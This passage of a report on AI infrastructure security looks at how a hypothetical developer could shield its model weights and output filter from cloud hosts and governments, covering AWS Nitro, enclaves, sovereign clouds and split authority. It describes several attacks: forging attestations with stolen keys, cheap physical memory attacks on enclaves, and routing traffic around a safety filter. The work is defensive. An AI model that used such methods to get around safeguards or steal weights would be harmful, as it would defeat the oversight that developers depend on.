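AWS expects few customers to use External Key Store and advises most of them against it because, it says, the risks outweigh the "perceived security benefits". It says that customers who asked for the feature without a regulatory reason all chose an ordinary key instead once they understood the work involved. An ordinary key is probably the right choice for a company that worries mainly about downtime. AWS's advice is less useful to a developer that worries mainly about AWS itself, because AWS treats keeping keys away from itself as a matter of compliance.

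Tarn could limit the drawbacks by putting only its weights and a few other secrets under the external key, much as AWS recommends for critical workloads. It would need to choose carefully which safeguards depend on that key, because if the output filter's files were under it, a filter that crashed during a key outage could not restart. Tarn should therefore have the system fail closed, so that the model stops when the filter does, and accept that a fault in its own key server may take the whole service offline.

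## Can a model run on hardware that its provider cannot inspect?

An external key stops protecting a model's weights once a machine decrypts them to run the model. Homomorphic encryption could in principle let a machine calculate with the weights while they stay encrypted, but it cannot yet handle the scale and speed that AI models need, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere inside the provider's building.

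Cloud providers have two main ways to prevent themselves from inspecting a model that runs on their hardware. One is to build servers that their own staff cannot log in to, as AWS does. The other is confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts a program's memory while it runs and gives the customer signed evidence of which software is running. A developer can combine the two.

### A server with no login

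On a conventional server, the provider's management software shares the main processor with customers' programs. AWS's Nitro System moves most of that management work to separate hardware. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes three parts.

- Nitro Cards are small computers inside the server's case that handle networking, storage and encryption. The main card, the Nitro Controller, is the only gateway between the server and AWS's control plane.
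- The Nitro Security Chip sits on the main circuit board. It blocks unapproved changes to the board's firmware, and it holds the main processors idle at start-up until the Controller has checked that firmware.
- The Nitro Hypervisor has no networking software, general file system or command line.

An AWS engineer therefore has no way to log in to a Nitro server. AWS says this makes rare faults harder to diagnose, because its engineers cannot examine the affected server directly and have to work with the customer to reproduce the fault on special test hardware. Google and Microsoft both keep emergency procedures for opening customer data, but Nitro's design includes none.

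### What NCC Group reviewed

AWS hired NCC Group to review Nitro from late 2022 into early 2023. Redford and Kuan (2023) concluded in *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad*, the Spanish edition of the firm's report, that the design fully supported seven claims. AWS had claimed that its employees cannot log in to a server, read customers' content through administrative commands, read it from encrypted disks, or read encrypted network traffic. It had also claimed that every administrative command requires authorisation and leaves a log entry, and that servers run only tested and signed software.

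Redford and Kuan reviewed Nitro's design by interviewing senior Nitro engineers and reading AWS's internal documents. They did no practical testing and could not confirm that AWS had built what its engineers described. They did not assess the hypervisor, firmware, cards, physical security or wider control plane. They also gave no assurance about later changes to the technology or the policy, whether AWS chose those changes or was forced to make them.

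In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, an announcement on AWS's blog, Saidi says that NCC Group "independently validated our approach". That is fair if "approach" means the design, but a customer could easily think NCC Group had tried and failed to break into a server.

The review is most reassuring about lone insiders. Redford and Kuan found that AWS's procedures would stop a malicious operator, or even a malicious Nitro developer, from introducing unauthorised functions. Quotas also limit how many machines one operator can affect in a given time, so the harm from a rogue employee would resemble a small hardware failure. But AWS decides which functions to authorise, and the reviewers did not examine what would happen if it approved a harmful one.

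AWS's Service Terms also now state that its personnel have no access to customers' content on Nitro virtual machines, according to Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*. A customer could sue if AWS breached this term but would struggle to detect a breach, since AWS customers waive any right of physical access to its servers.

### Who can change Nitro's firmware?

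Annapurna Labs, a chip designer that Amazon bought in 2015, designs AWS's Nitro cards, and AWS engineers write and maintain their firmware. When a server starts, the Nitro Controller checks each piece of software and takes the server out of service if anything has changed without approval. This is a strong defence against an intruder, but it doesn't prevent AWS from changing the software, because AWS signs the approved versions.

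AWS can also replace the firmware and the whole hypervisor while customers' machines are running, with what it calls "near-imperceptible" effects on performance. This helps security, because AWS can fix a flaw without waiting for customers to restart. It also means that Tarn, the invented developer, would probably not notice an update that let AWS read its memory.

AWS lets customers check some of the software on a server through attestation, a signed report of which software is running. According to Wilson's *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (2026), AWS introduced Nitro Enclaves, isolated compartments inside a virtual machine that support attestation, in 2020, and added attestation for whole virtual machines in 2025. Tarn could use either feature to confirm that nobody had altered its own program. But AWS's platform signs the report, so Tarn can trust the report only if it trusts the platform.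 *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), an independent security analysis by Trail of Bits, says users must assume the hypervisor "behaves correctly and not maliciously".

### A proof about the hypervisor

In 2026 AWS narrowed this assumption by introducing the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program that sits beneath the rest of the hypervisor and controls all access to customers' memory. An engineer who hid a spying function elsewhere in the hypervisor could not use it to read that memory unless the engine also had a flaw or a hidden function.

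AWS used formal verification to check the engine. Its engineers wrote a mathematical description of what the code should do, then proved that the code does this in every possible situation, using software to check each step of the proof. Ordinary testing covers only the situations that somebody thought to try. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) described about 260,000 lines of models and proofs, and by 2026 Wilson gave a figure of 330,000.

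The main results are that nobody without authorisation can read a virtual machine's private data (confidentiality) or modify it (integrity). Mulligan explains that the confidentiality proof makes an exception for permitted flows of information out of a virtual machine, so its value depends partly on what AWS permits. The proof also assumes that the hardware and the compiler, which turns source code into a working program, are correct. According to Saidi, it so far covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and AWS plans to extend it.

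At its release, the engine ran only on servers with Graviton5, a processor that AWS designs. A developer whose AI chips sit in servers with Intel or AMD processors does not yet benefit from it.

A proof about source code also does not show which code a particular server is running. AWS could publish a verified engine and install a different one. Saidi says the company plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs, which would be an improvement on interviews with its engineers. Customers would still need a way to check that their own servers run the version the inspectors saw.

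### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing is meant to give customers that evidence without relying on the host. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a protected area of the machine whose memory the operating system and hypervisor cannot read. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, while Intel's older SGX protects individual programs.

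Suppose Tarn wants to run its model in an enclave on a rented machine. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, set out a design that works roughly as follows.

1. Tarn writes a small program that can load a model and run it. The program contains no secrets. Tarn calculates its measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the program.
2. The provider starts the program on its machine. As each layer of software starts, the hardware measures it and records the result.
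3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys inside the enclave. The hardware puts the measurements and the public key into an attestation and signs it.
4. The program sends the attestation to Tarn's key manager, which checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected ones. If they match, it encrypts the data key for the weights with the temporary public key and sends it back. The provider carries both messages but cannot read the data key.
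5. The program decrypts the weights inside the enclave. The processor encrypts whatever the program writes to memory, so the provider's software sees only unreadable data.
6. The program passes the weights to an accelerator, the specialised chip that does most of the model's calculations.

With Intel's and AMD's versions, the processor maker's hardware signs the attestation, so Tarn can detect a false answer from the provider's hypervisor. The provider can still refuse to start Tarn's program, but if it starts a different one, the measurements do not match and Tarn's key manager does not release the key.

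Step 6 is difficult because the accelerator is a separate device, and the weights have to be sent to it. Some accelerators have their own enclave, so Tarn's key can go straight to the accelerator while the main processor only passes along encrypted data. Alternatively, the processor and the accelerator can each have an enclave, with an encrypted link between them.

If the accelerator has no enclave, the provider can attach it to the processor's enclave and block other software from using it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach "is not airtight", because the model's weights travel unencrypted between the processor and the accelerator. They also do not discuss the connections between accelerators, although large models normally run on many of them.

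### What a developer needs from its host

Anthropic gives the security of model weights as one of two main reasons to adopt this technology. Its paper with Pattern Labs proposes a design and doesn't describe how Claude runs today, but it is a useful list of what Tarn would have to ask for. The design assumes an attacker who controls everything outside the enclave, including the rest of the machine, the network and the storage.

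| What Tarn needs | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Hardware that isolates memory and turns off debugging tools | The host reads the weights or watches the program run |
| A hardware signing key that nobody has stolen, and accurate measurements | The host forges an attestation |
| A key manager outside the host's control | The host bypasses the rule about who gets the key |
| Source code that Tarn and the host can both inspect | The program leaks the weights, or the host's customers' data |
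| A build process that either party can repeat with an identical result | Whoever builds the program adds something that is not in the source code |
| Prompt removal of old programs' access to the key | An attacker runs an outdated version with a known flaw |
| Limits on the host's control plane | The host shuts down, duplicates or reconfigures the machine |

Tarn could meet some of these needs itself. It could connect its key manager only when a machine has to load the weights, which would give an attacker fewer chances to request the key. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights also requires, for the most dangerous models, that the enclave generate the key and never release it, which could leave even the developer unable to read its own weights.

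Users' questions need separate protection. If the provider decrypts them at the edge of its network and forwards them to the enclave, it can read every conversation even though it cannot read the model. To prevent this, the user's software can check the attestation and encrypt each question so that only the enclave can read it. The AI developer Cohere sells a service of this kind, and its *Security Model* lists the infrastructure provider among the parties that could otherwise read customers' data.

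Pattern Labs and Anthropic concentrate on secrecy, but Tarn could use the same mechanism to protect its output filter. If the filter were part of the measured program, removing it would change the measurement, and Tarn's key manager would not release the weights. The provider could not route traffic around the filter, because no other program would have a readable copy of the model. However, every update to the filter would need a new measurement, and a complicated filter would give attackers more code to exploit. The design would still protect against the provider's power to change the filter, which external keys hardly affect.

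No arrangement of enclaves can stop the provider from withholding service. The provider can still switch off the machine, and Tarn's only protection is that the weights stay encrypted.

### Apple's public software log

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, deals with secret software changes differently. It processes AI requests from iPhones and other Apple devices on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple says that these servers, like AWS's, give its staff no remote login.

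Apple also publishes the measurement of every version of the servers' software in a public, append-only log, where it cannot alter or delete old entries without leaving evidence. A user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested software appears in the log. Apple publishes the software too, so that outside researchers can examine it. Requests travel through another company's relay, which makes it harder for Apple to direct a particular person's requests to a particular server.

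If Apple wanted its servers to copy users' requests, it would have to publish the altered software in a public log, where researchers might find it, or tamper with the hardware. A government that secretly ordered such a change would have the same problem. AWS does not mention a comparable log in its account of Nitro updates. If AWS kept one for its hypervisor, and customers' key managers could check each server against it, an update made for one customer would be much harder to hide.

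Even with the log, Apple's system depends on Apple, which designs the chips, writes the software and controls the devices that check the log. The log helps only if someone competent reads what Apple publishes. Apple built the service to protect its users' requests, not to let an outside developer hide a model from Apple.

Other companies may copy the approach. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on LessWrong, puts the chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch similar services by mid-2027 at about 70%. It also says that a subpoena could not compel the provider to disclose users' questions. That is plausible for questions the provider cannot read, but it leaves open whether a government could order the provider to change the software first.

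### Which accelerators support it?

A developer can use these protections only if its accelerators support them.

| Accelerator | Support for confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Built into the chip |
| Google TPU | None as of late 2025 or soon after |
| Amazon Trainium | Relies on the Nitro System; it is unclear whether the chip has an enclave of its own |

Nvidia's H100 with confidential computing went on sale in 2023, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a security blog. Google announced protected groups of H100 machines in May 2025. Google's own chips, TPUs, did not yet support the technology, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, written some time after November 2025. Wilson says that AWS enforces confidentiality across "AI accelerators by design", but gives no details about Trainium and presents the protection as part of Nitro. A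 customer using Trainium would then rely on AWS for the accelerator, the server around it and the signature on the attestation.

This matters for Anthropic because it runs Claude on all three kinds of chip. As elsiejang1 points out, weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them. If a developer protects its model perfectly on Nvidia's chips but also runs it on unprotected ones, an attacker will target the unprotected copy.

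Speed is probably not the main obstacle. Phala Network, a company that sells confidential computing, tested Nvidia's H100 in 2024 and found that the protection slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%. The slowdown was close to zero for larger models and longer requests, because most of the delay came from moving encrypted data in and out of the chip. Phala has an interest in reporting a low figure, and a test on a few chips is a poor guide to the slowdown for a leading model that runs on many. But a developer worried about theft would surely accept a delay of that size.

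### Physical attacks on protected memory

Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in enclaves. Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that recovered model weights by observing encrypted data, and a weakness that Google found in 2025 in how AMD's processors checked updates to their internal code. Chip makers can often fix such flaws with an update. Tarn's key manager can then refuse machines that have not installed it, as long as the attestation includes the version.

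Three attacks from autumn 2025 are harder to fix because they exploit physical access to a server's memory. The first two, Battering RAM and WireTap, work only on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail followed a few weeks later and works on DDR5, which the newest servers use.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hobbyist could assemble the equipment for the attack from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker needs physical access to the server and must also compromise the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. A burglar would struggle to do both, but the company that owns the server normally already has physical access and control of the kernel.

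The attack affects Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Its most serious result was the theft of an attestation key from an Intel machine that had every security update. Somebody with that key can sign a false report that an unprotected program is running inside an enclave.

Chuang and colleagues bypassed Nvidia's protection without breaking the encryption inside the accelerator. They presented an attestation from an Nvidia chip in another computer as their own, then ran AI programs without protection. The researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek, explained that Nvidia's system relies on the processor's enclave as its "trust anchor". One of the products they defeated was a toolkit from Phala, the company that had measured the H100's speed.

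A stolen attestation key would undermine step 4. Tarn's key manager would receive a valid signature and the right measurements, and would release the data key to a machine whose memory the provider could read. The provider might have to open only one server to get the attestation key, and Tarn need not be using that server. Tarn could reduce this risk by accepting attestations only from particular processors, and by checking that the number of key releases matched the number of machines it had started.

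Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks are out of scope, meaning they never claimed to stop them. Both published advisories, but neither plans to release a fix, according to SC Media. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them it could not correct the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

### When the attacker owns the building

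The chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they protect against because they expect servers to sit in guarded data centres, where the operator keeps intruders away. This is a reasonable division of labour for a bank that worries about hackers or about other customers on the same server. But a customer who wants protection from the operator must still trust the operator not to attack the machines physically.

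The remedies that Chuang and colleagues discuss have the same limitation. Some services now check that a processor is in a recognised cloud data centre before they trust its attestation. This stops a stranger from using a tampered machine at home. For Tarn, the check would only confirm that the processor was held by the company Tarn wanted to keep out. The researchers advise that users of enclaves "must ensure they trust their cloud".

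Current enclaves also fall short of the RAND standard that Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt. For models that need protection from leading cyber-capable institutions or stronger attackers, RAND's report requires enclaves with defences against physical attack. A developer cannot meet that requirement with processors whose makers exclude such attacks from the threats they defend against, unless it adds its own physical protection, such as sealed cases or independent guards. Under AWS's standard terms, an ordinary customer has no right even to visit the server.

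Despite these attacks, enclaves still make it harder for a provider to steal a model. Without an enclave, somebody who controls the hypervisor might copy the weights remotely. Stealing them from an enclave may require entering the data centre, handling the hardware, taking control of the machine's software and obtaining a key from Tarn without arousing suspicion. At a large provider, different teams probably control the building and the software, so more people would have to cooperate and the work would leave more traces. Nothing public suggests that a hyperscaler has ever done this to a customer. But a senior executive could order the teams to cooperate, and the $1,000 cost of the equipment is trivial beside the value of a leading model.

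### The remaining trusted parties

Even if nobody touches the hardware, each design leaves the customer relying on particular companies.

| Role | AWS Nitro | Intel or AMD enclave with an Nvidia accelerator | Apple's Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs the security hardware | AWS | Intel or AMD, and Nvidia | Apple |
| Provides the root of the attestation | AWS | Intel or AMD, and Nvidia | Apple |
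| Writes the software that handles readable data | The customer, with AWS's hypervisor beneath it | The customer and its software suppliers | Apple |
| Controls the building | AWS | The cloud provider | Apple |

Customers must first trust the chip maker, because they cannot check a processor by looking at it. A deliberate flaw could look just like a mistake. The attestation service is a separate point of failure, because anyone who obtains its signing keys can vouch for a false enclave without altering a processor. For example, all SGX and TDX attestations depend on one component that Intel signs.

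An attestation also proves only that a known program is running, not that it is safe. Tarn's enclave would probably include an operating system, standard AI libraries and other outside code, and a weakness in any of them could leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend including as little outside code as possible. They also call the computers that build the program "an extremely fruitful target", because code an attacker adds there becomes part of the approved measurement. If Tarn built its program on machines rented from the same provider, the provider could alter it before anyone measured it.

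The table also shows the advantage of buying protection from a company other than the host. If Intel makes the processor, Nvidia makes the accelerator and Microsoft runs the data centre, Microsoft cannot sign a false attestation without a physical attack, an unknown flaw or a chip maker's help. A provider that designs its own chips can make the whole system simpler and perhaps more secure against outsiders, as AWS has done, but its customers lose that separation. But Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so separating the chip maker from the host is less useful against the US government, which could put pressure on both.

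## Does a sovereign cloud, a second provider or owned hardware remove the dependence?

A developer that cannot hide a running model from its host can try changing the host. It could move to a sovereign cloud, a service whose staff, control or ownership are kept in a chosen country or region. It could also use several providers at once or buy its own machines. Each option takes some power away from the original provider but usually gives it to someone else.

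### A guarantee Microsoft could not give

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. According to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*, the inquiry asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's explicit agreement. Heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that the question concerned data Microsoft receives through UGAP, a central purchasing body for schools and town halls.

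Carniaux could not give the guarantee. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes Microsoft as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data," though Microsoft added that no European customer had been affected so far. Microsoft can be compelled because the CLOUD Act applies to any data a provider controls, wherever the data are.

In May 2026 an inquiry by the National Assembly, the lower house of parliament, put a similar question to Microsoft, Google and AWS, again under oath. Their answers, recorded in *Compte rendu n° 44* (Assemblée nationale, 2026), differed. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud said the company would cooperate with a judge from any country where it operates, even if the material it supplied was unusable. Arnaud David of AWS said the situation had never arisen and that AWS often had no technical means of reaching the data. Corine de Bilbao, president of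 Microsoft France, said Microsoft contests such demands in court and had never handed over data from European public bodies, but that there had been one case involving a private company in the past three years.

She did not say where that company was based or when Microsoft complied, so her answer may not contradict the one from 2025. But the assurance about public bodies does not cover an AI developer, which is a private company. De Bilbao also said that Microsoft does not hand over its customers' encryption keys. Since Microsoft gave the FBI the recovery keys to three laptops in 2025, she must have meant a narrower group of keys.

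### Local disks, local staff and a local subsidiary

The most basic sovereign service keeps data in the region. Microsoft finished its EU Data Boundary in 2025 to store and process European customers' data within the EU and a few neighbouring countries. That may help a customer comply with privacy rules, but Microsoft still runs the machines and keeps all four powers: to read, change, impersonate and withhold.

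AWS goes further with its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026 with its first data centres in Germany and is physically separate from AWS's other infrastructure. Only EU residents working in the EU control its daily operations, according to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and AWS is gradually restricting this work to EU citizens. An American executive who wanted the weights of Tarn, the invented developer, would therefore need help from people in Europe, who might break European law by helping.

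Those people still work for Amazon. AWS has set up a German parent company whose three subsidiaries employ the staff and own the infrastructure, but Amazon owns the whole group. Three of the five advisory board members are also Amazon employees, according to Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe*. An American court might well decide that Amazon controls any data its subsidiary can read. The German managers could refuse to cooperate, which would put Amazon in a difficult position, but a customer cannot know in advance whether they would.

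The arrangement is more convincing as protection against a sudden shutdown. The European staff have a complete copy of the source code and the training to maintain it, and AWS says the service could keep running if Europe lost its connection to the rest of the world. AWS also promises customers twelve months' notice before it ends any part of the service. These measures would help if AWS decided to leave for commercial reasons or if someone cut the cables. They would help less against sanctions, because a contract with a customer does not release Amazon from American law.

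US sanctions can limit whom Google serves in Europe. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, is under US sanctions. At a French National Assembly inquiry, the chair, Philippe Latombe, asked Google whether Guillou could open a Gmail account, even for private use. Google's Geraud de Lescazes confirmed that Guillou could not, although the company has a French subsidiary and about 1,350 employees in France.

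### French operators of American software

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards a qualification called SecNumCloud that covers ownership as well as security. It has 263 requirements and lasts three years, with a third of the service audited each year, according to LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud, premier bilan 10 ans après la sortie du référentiel*. ANSSI added protection against foreign law in 2022. Its head, Vincent Strubel, wrote in January 2026 that rules on a provider's headquarters and shareholders were the only known way to address that risk. LeMagIT's *Cloud de confiance ou « d'obéissance » ?* interprets this as ruling out the sovereign clouds of AWS and Microsoft.

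Two French ventures try to meet these rules while using a hyperscaler's software.

S3NS sells Google's cloud technology under the control of Thales, a French defence company. Google owns 5% of S3NS and has an observer's seat on its board, with no vote or veto. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, qualified the service on 17 December 2025, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*.

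Bleu licenses Microsoft's Azure technology, but Microsoft owns no shares in it. Capgemini, an IT services company, and Orange, a telecommunications company, each own half, according to the European Commission's merger review. Bleu was still working towards SecNumCloud qualification in September 2026 and hoped to get it by the end of the year, according to ChannelNews' *Bleu obtient les certifications ISO 27001 et HDS*. An incomplete list of qualified providers in Clubic's *Grande nouvelle pour Free Pro, qui décroche enfin le graal* on 1 December included S3NS but not Bleu.

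Google's arrangement with Thales differs from AWS's model mainly in how software reaches the machines. Google puts each update or new service on a secure quarantine server. Thales has access to the code and alone decides whether and when to install it. Google cannot enter the system and does not know what happens after delivery. According to Strubel, an American order to Google would achieve nothing because Google has no access to the data.

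That seems right for the powers to read and impersonate. Google could still try to use the power to change by hiding a harmful function in an update, and Thales's engineers might miss it because updates arrive continuously. But a function that copied Tarn's weights would also have to send a very large amount of data out past Thales's monitoring and security layers. Sabotage would be easier, because a function that stopped the machines would not have to send anything out.

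AI developers have some choice of sovereign cloud services. Bleu rents out AI chips to customers with their own models and plans to offer hosted models in 2027, according to LeMagIT's *Bleu*. Its founders originally meant it to serve only French operators of vital or essential services. Orange Business, which also has SecNumCloud qualification, offers dedicated AI servers for training and running models, according to ChannelNews' *Orange Business obtient une seconde qualification SecNumCloud pour Cloud Avenue*. Neither company appears to have hosted the training of a leading model, and a developer that needs hundreds of thousands of chips may choose a hyperscaler because hyperscalers have a much greater supply.

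### Running without updates

Google and Microsoft can also stop supplying updates, or their government can make them stop. Strubel estimates that S3NS and Bleu could then keep their services in working order for six to twelve months. Thales has publicly promised twelve months.

How safe the service would be during those months is disputed. Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology and cybersecurity director, told the National Assembly that systems without updates do not stop overnight, and that the risk would become serious after something like six months or more. He argued that an attack usually needs ten to twenty small steps, so defenders can stop it by blocking one step, without repairing the original flaw. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, cited an ANSSI estimate that attackers take five days on average to find and exploit an unrepaired flaw, and said other specialists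 had told her 24 hours.

Both could be correct, because most customers are not valuable enough to justify a ten-step attack. The weights of a leading model probably are, so Tarn should plan on the shorter times. It would have months to move its service, but a capable attacker might have a way in within days.

Buying from a company with no link to a hyperscaler reduces this problem but does not remove it. Free Pro, a French company that qualified on 1 December 2026, built its service on software from VMware, which the American company Broadcom now owns. Strubel points out that every cloud depends on processors and software that somebody else designs or updates. He says that SecNumCloud "does not mean the absence of dependence".

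### A different government

A customer who moves from AWS to S3NS escapes some American orders but comes more fully under French law. French authorities already send Google about 15,000 demands a year, and Google answers about 80% of them. An EU regulation adopted in 2023 lets an authority in one member state order a cloud provider directly to produce electronic evidence, wherever the data is stored. S3NS is also more closely tied to the French government than Google is to the American one, because the French state is the largest shareholder in S3NS's parent company, Thales.

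This may be a good exchange for a British developer that fears American sanctions, but it is a bad one for a French developer whose safeguards are supposed to stop French officials from misusing its model. SecNumCloud was designed to protect customers against foreign governments, not against the French government.

### Copying a service across providers

A developer that uses several cloud providers usually copies its service to each one, so that each can run the whole model. Anthropic does this with Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms.

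Keeping a copy of data elsewhere is good protection against the loss of any one site. Julien Lépine of AWS told the National Assembly that, within hours of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, AWS helped to secure more than ten petabytes of data from 42 Ukrainian government bodies, out of reach of attacks on local data centres. A copy elsewhere also protects against a provider's decision to withhold service, provided that it is somewhere that provider doesn't control.

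The drawback is that each additional host with a full copy could read it. Suppose that in a given year each provider has a 1% chance of cutting Tarn off and, separately, a 1% chance of copying its weights. If Tarn goes from one provider to three that act independently, the chance that all of them cut it off falls from 1% to 0.01³, or one in a million. The chance that at least one of them copies the weights rises from 1% to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%.

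The figure of one in a million also assumes that nothing could make all three providers act together. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have the same government, and between them they have about 70% of the European cloud market, so a customer's second provider is likely to be American as well. If there is a 0.5% chance that Washington orders every American host to drop Tarn, the risk of losing the service is about 1.5% with one provider and 0.5% with three. Adding a fourth American provider would hardly lower it further. (These probabilities are invented, but any plausible chance of a common order would outweigh one in a million.)

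A second provider is useful only if the service already works there. France's national health data platform, founded in 2019, chose Microsoft to host it for what was supposed to be two years. The French Senate's *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, the summary of its procurement inquiry's report, found that six years later the platform had never carried out its plan for leaving and that moving would now cost far more than a French host would have cost at the start. Google and AWS say they no longer charge departing customers to transfer their data out, but an AI developer would also have to reserve scarce chips at the second provider and adapt its software to them.

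### Dividing authority among providers

A developer can instead split the authority over one service among providers so that none of them can act alone.

Suppose Tarn runs its model with an American host, keeps the master key with a French company and sends a copy of its audit log to a third provider. The American host can then open the stored weights only if the French company's key manager releases the data key, and it cannot rewrite the copied log. Both approvals in Tarn's release procedure currently come from a single identity service. If one approver instead logs in through the host and the other through the French company, neither company can forge both approvals.

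If the program that checks the approvals runs on the host's machines, the host can alter that program and ignore the French company. Tarn would have to run it somewhere else, or have the key manager release the weights only to versions of the model that have both approvals. Once the host's machines have loaded the weights, dividing the key no longer protects them, and Tarn has to rely on the hardware's memory protection.

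Tarn might also split the model, with half its layers at one provider and half at another, so that neither host had a complete copy. But the two halves would have to exchange data for every word the model produced, which would be slow, and an attacker who controlled one half could still learn something about the other from the data it sent back.

Division has the opposite effect from copying. It makes reading and impersonation harder because several parties must cooperate, but it makes withholding easier because any essential party can stop the service by refusing to do its part. Requiring any two of three parties to agree is a compromise between division and copying. The choice of countries matters in both cases. With two American companies, Tarn has two sets of managers and engineers who might object, but the US government can order both companies to comply and forbid them to tell Tarn.

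### Owning the machines

Tarn could buy its own servers instead of renting them. It would no longer have to decide whether to admit a host's support engineers, and no outside control plane could copy its disks or route traffic around its output filter. A government that wanted the weights would normally have to approach Tarn itself, which is a considerable improvement on a secret order to a cloud provider.

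The hyperscalers sell products for customers who want to own their hardware and still use the hyperscalers' software. With Microsoft's Azure Local, a customer buys the hardware from a reseller, installs it in its own data centre and can disconnect it entirely from Microsoft's platform. Google has a similar product, which Geraud de Lescazes said nobody could disconnect because it was already disconnected. The customer still depends on Microsoft or Google for updates, much as S3NS and Bleu do, and has to do more of the installation itself.

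A leading AI developer that wants to own its hardware has to build on a much larger scale. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would spend $50 billion on custom-built data centres in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a company that supplies computing to AI developers. It expected sites to open during 2026. The $50 billion is less than half of what Anthropic has committed to Google alone, so Anthropic will still rent a large amount of computing elsewhere. If Fluidstack's employees ran the new sites, Anthropic would also still depend on another company there, because those employees would have the kind of access that Amazon's have now.

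A company can own its servers and still rent the building that houses them. AWS told the National Assembly that it operates from fifteen data centres in France and owns none of them. Google and Microsoft also rent their space in France. The landlord may control the doors, cooling and electricity supply, although a tenant can add its own locks and cameras.

A company that owns its data centre and everything in it still depends on others for permission to build and for electricity. Google wants to build a data centre on 195 hectares near Châteauroux, in central France. The state's local representative co-chairs the project's steering committee, both electricity network operators take part, and in May 2026 Google did not yet have a building permit. Once the site is open, an electricity supplier or network operator could cut off its power, but doing so would not let them read the model weights.

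Chip makers keep more influence than power companies do, because Tarn still has to trust their processors and firmware. Tarn can decide when to install an update, but if it waits too long, attackers may exploit the flaws the update fixes.

Customers may also overlook some of their dependence on the provider. If Tarn moves its model into its own building but keeps its employees' accounts in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, Entra can still issue a login that Tarn's servers will accept. To remove that dependence, Tarn would also have to run its own identity service and defend it at least as well as Microsoft defends Entra.

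Cloud providers' main argument against owned hardware is security. AWS says that it blocked more than 300 million attempted ransomware attacks in 2025, and that it gives customers a level of protection they could not achieve alone. AWS has an interest in saying so, but few developers can match its security staff. A developer that fears foreign spies more than its cloud provider might be less safe in its own data centre.

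Owning the hardware also doesn't protect a developer from orders addressed to it. The US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 went to Anthropic, which would have had to obey it even if it had run the models on its own machines. And if Tarn owned its hardware and its leaders tried to seize power, no outside host could refuse to run their model.

The table assumes that Tarn builds each arrangement properly, and its last column includes parties that could withhold service under orders.

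| Option | Read | Change | Impersonate | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign cloud: hyperscaler's local subsidiary | The subsidiary, and perhaps its parent | The subsidiary and its parent, through software | The subsidiary, and perhaps its parent | The subsidiary or its parent, though a sudden shutdown from abroad is harder |
| Sovereign cloud: locally owned operator | The operator; the hyperscaler only through a hidden function in an update | The operator; the hyperscaler through updates the operator accepts | The operator | The operator at once; the hyperscaler gradually, by stopping updates |
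| Several providers: copied service | Any one host | Any host, for its own copy | Any host, for its own copy; all copies if they share an identity service | Only all the hosts together, or a government with authority over them all |
| Several providers: divided authority | For stored weights, the host and key holder together; for a running model, possibly the host alone | The host alone, except where another party checks the software | Only the separate identity services together | Any party whose part is essential |
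| Owned hardware | Tarn's staff; chip makers through a hidden flaw | Tarn's staff; suppliers through firmware or software | Whoever runs Tarn's identity service | Tarn's leaders; power and network companies; a government by direct order |

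## How can safeguards be arranged so that no single provider or government can switch them off?

Tarn, the invented developer, cannot stop its host from turning off the machines and ending the service. But it can try to ensure that nobody can run the model without its safeguards unless several independent parties agree. The host then could not quietly remove the output filter or give itself the weights.

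Suppose Tarn and its host are both American, and the rented machines support confidential computing, so the hardware can report which program is running before anyone releases a key to it.

### Listing every authority

Tarn starts by listing everyone who could override each of its six safeguards. In the original design, the host was on all six lists because it could use its identity service to impersonate any employee. A careful list also includes Tarn's own administrators, the company that stores its source code, and whoever can reset an employee's account. Next to each name, Tarn writes which governments could give that party orders.

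The exercise often shows that parties are less separate than they look. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer that splits users' secret keys among virtual machines at several cloud providers. The developer still administers all the machines, so anyone who steals its login can collect every piece. The paper describes giving control to different organisations, with different clouds and types of hardware, as a good approximation of independence. Tarn therefore has to limit its chief administrator's power as well as its host's.

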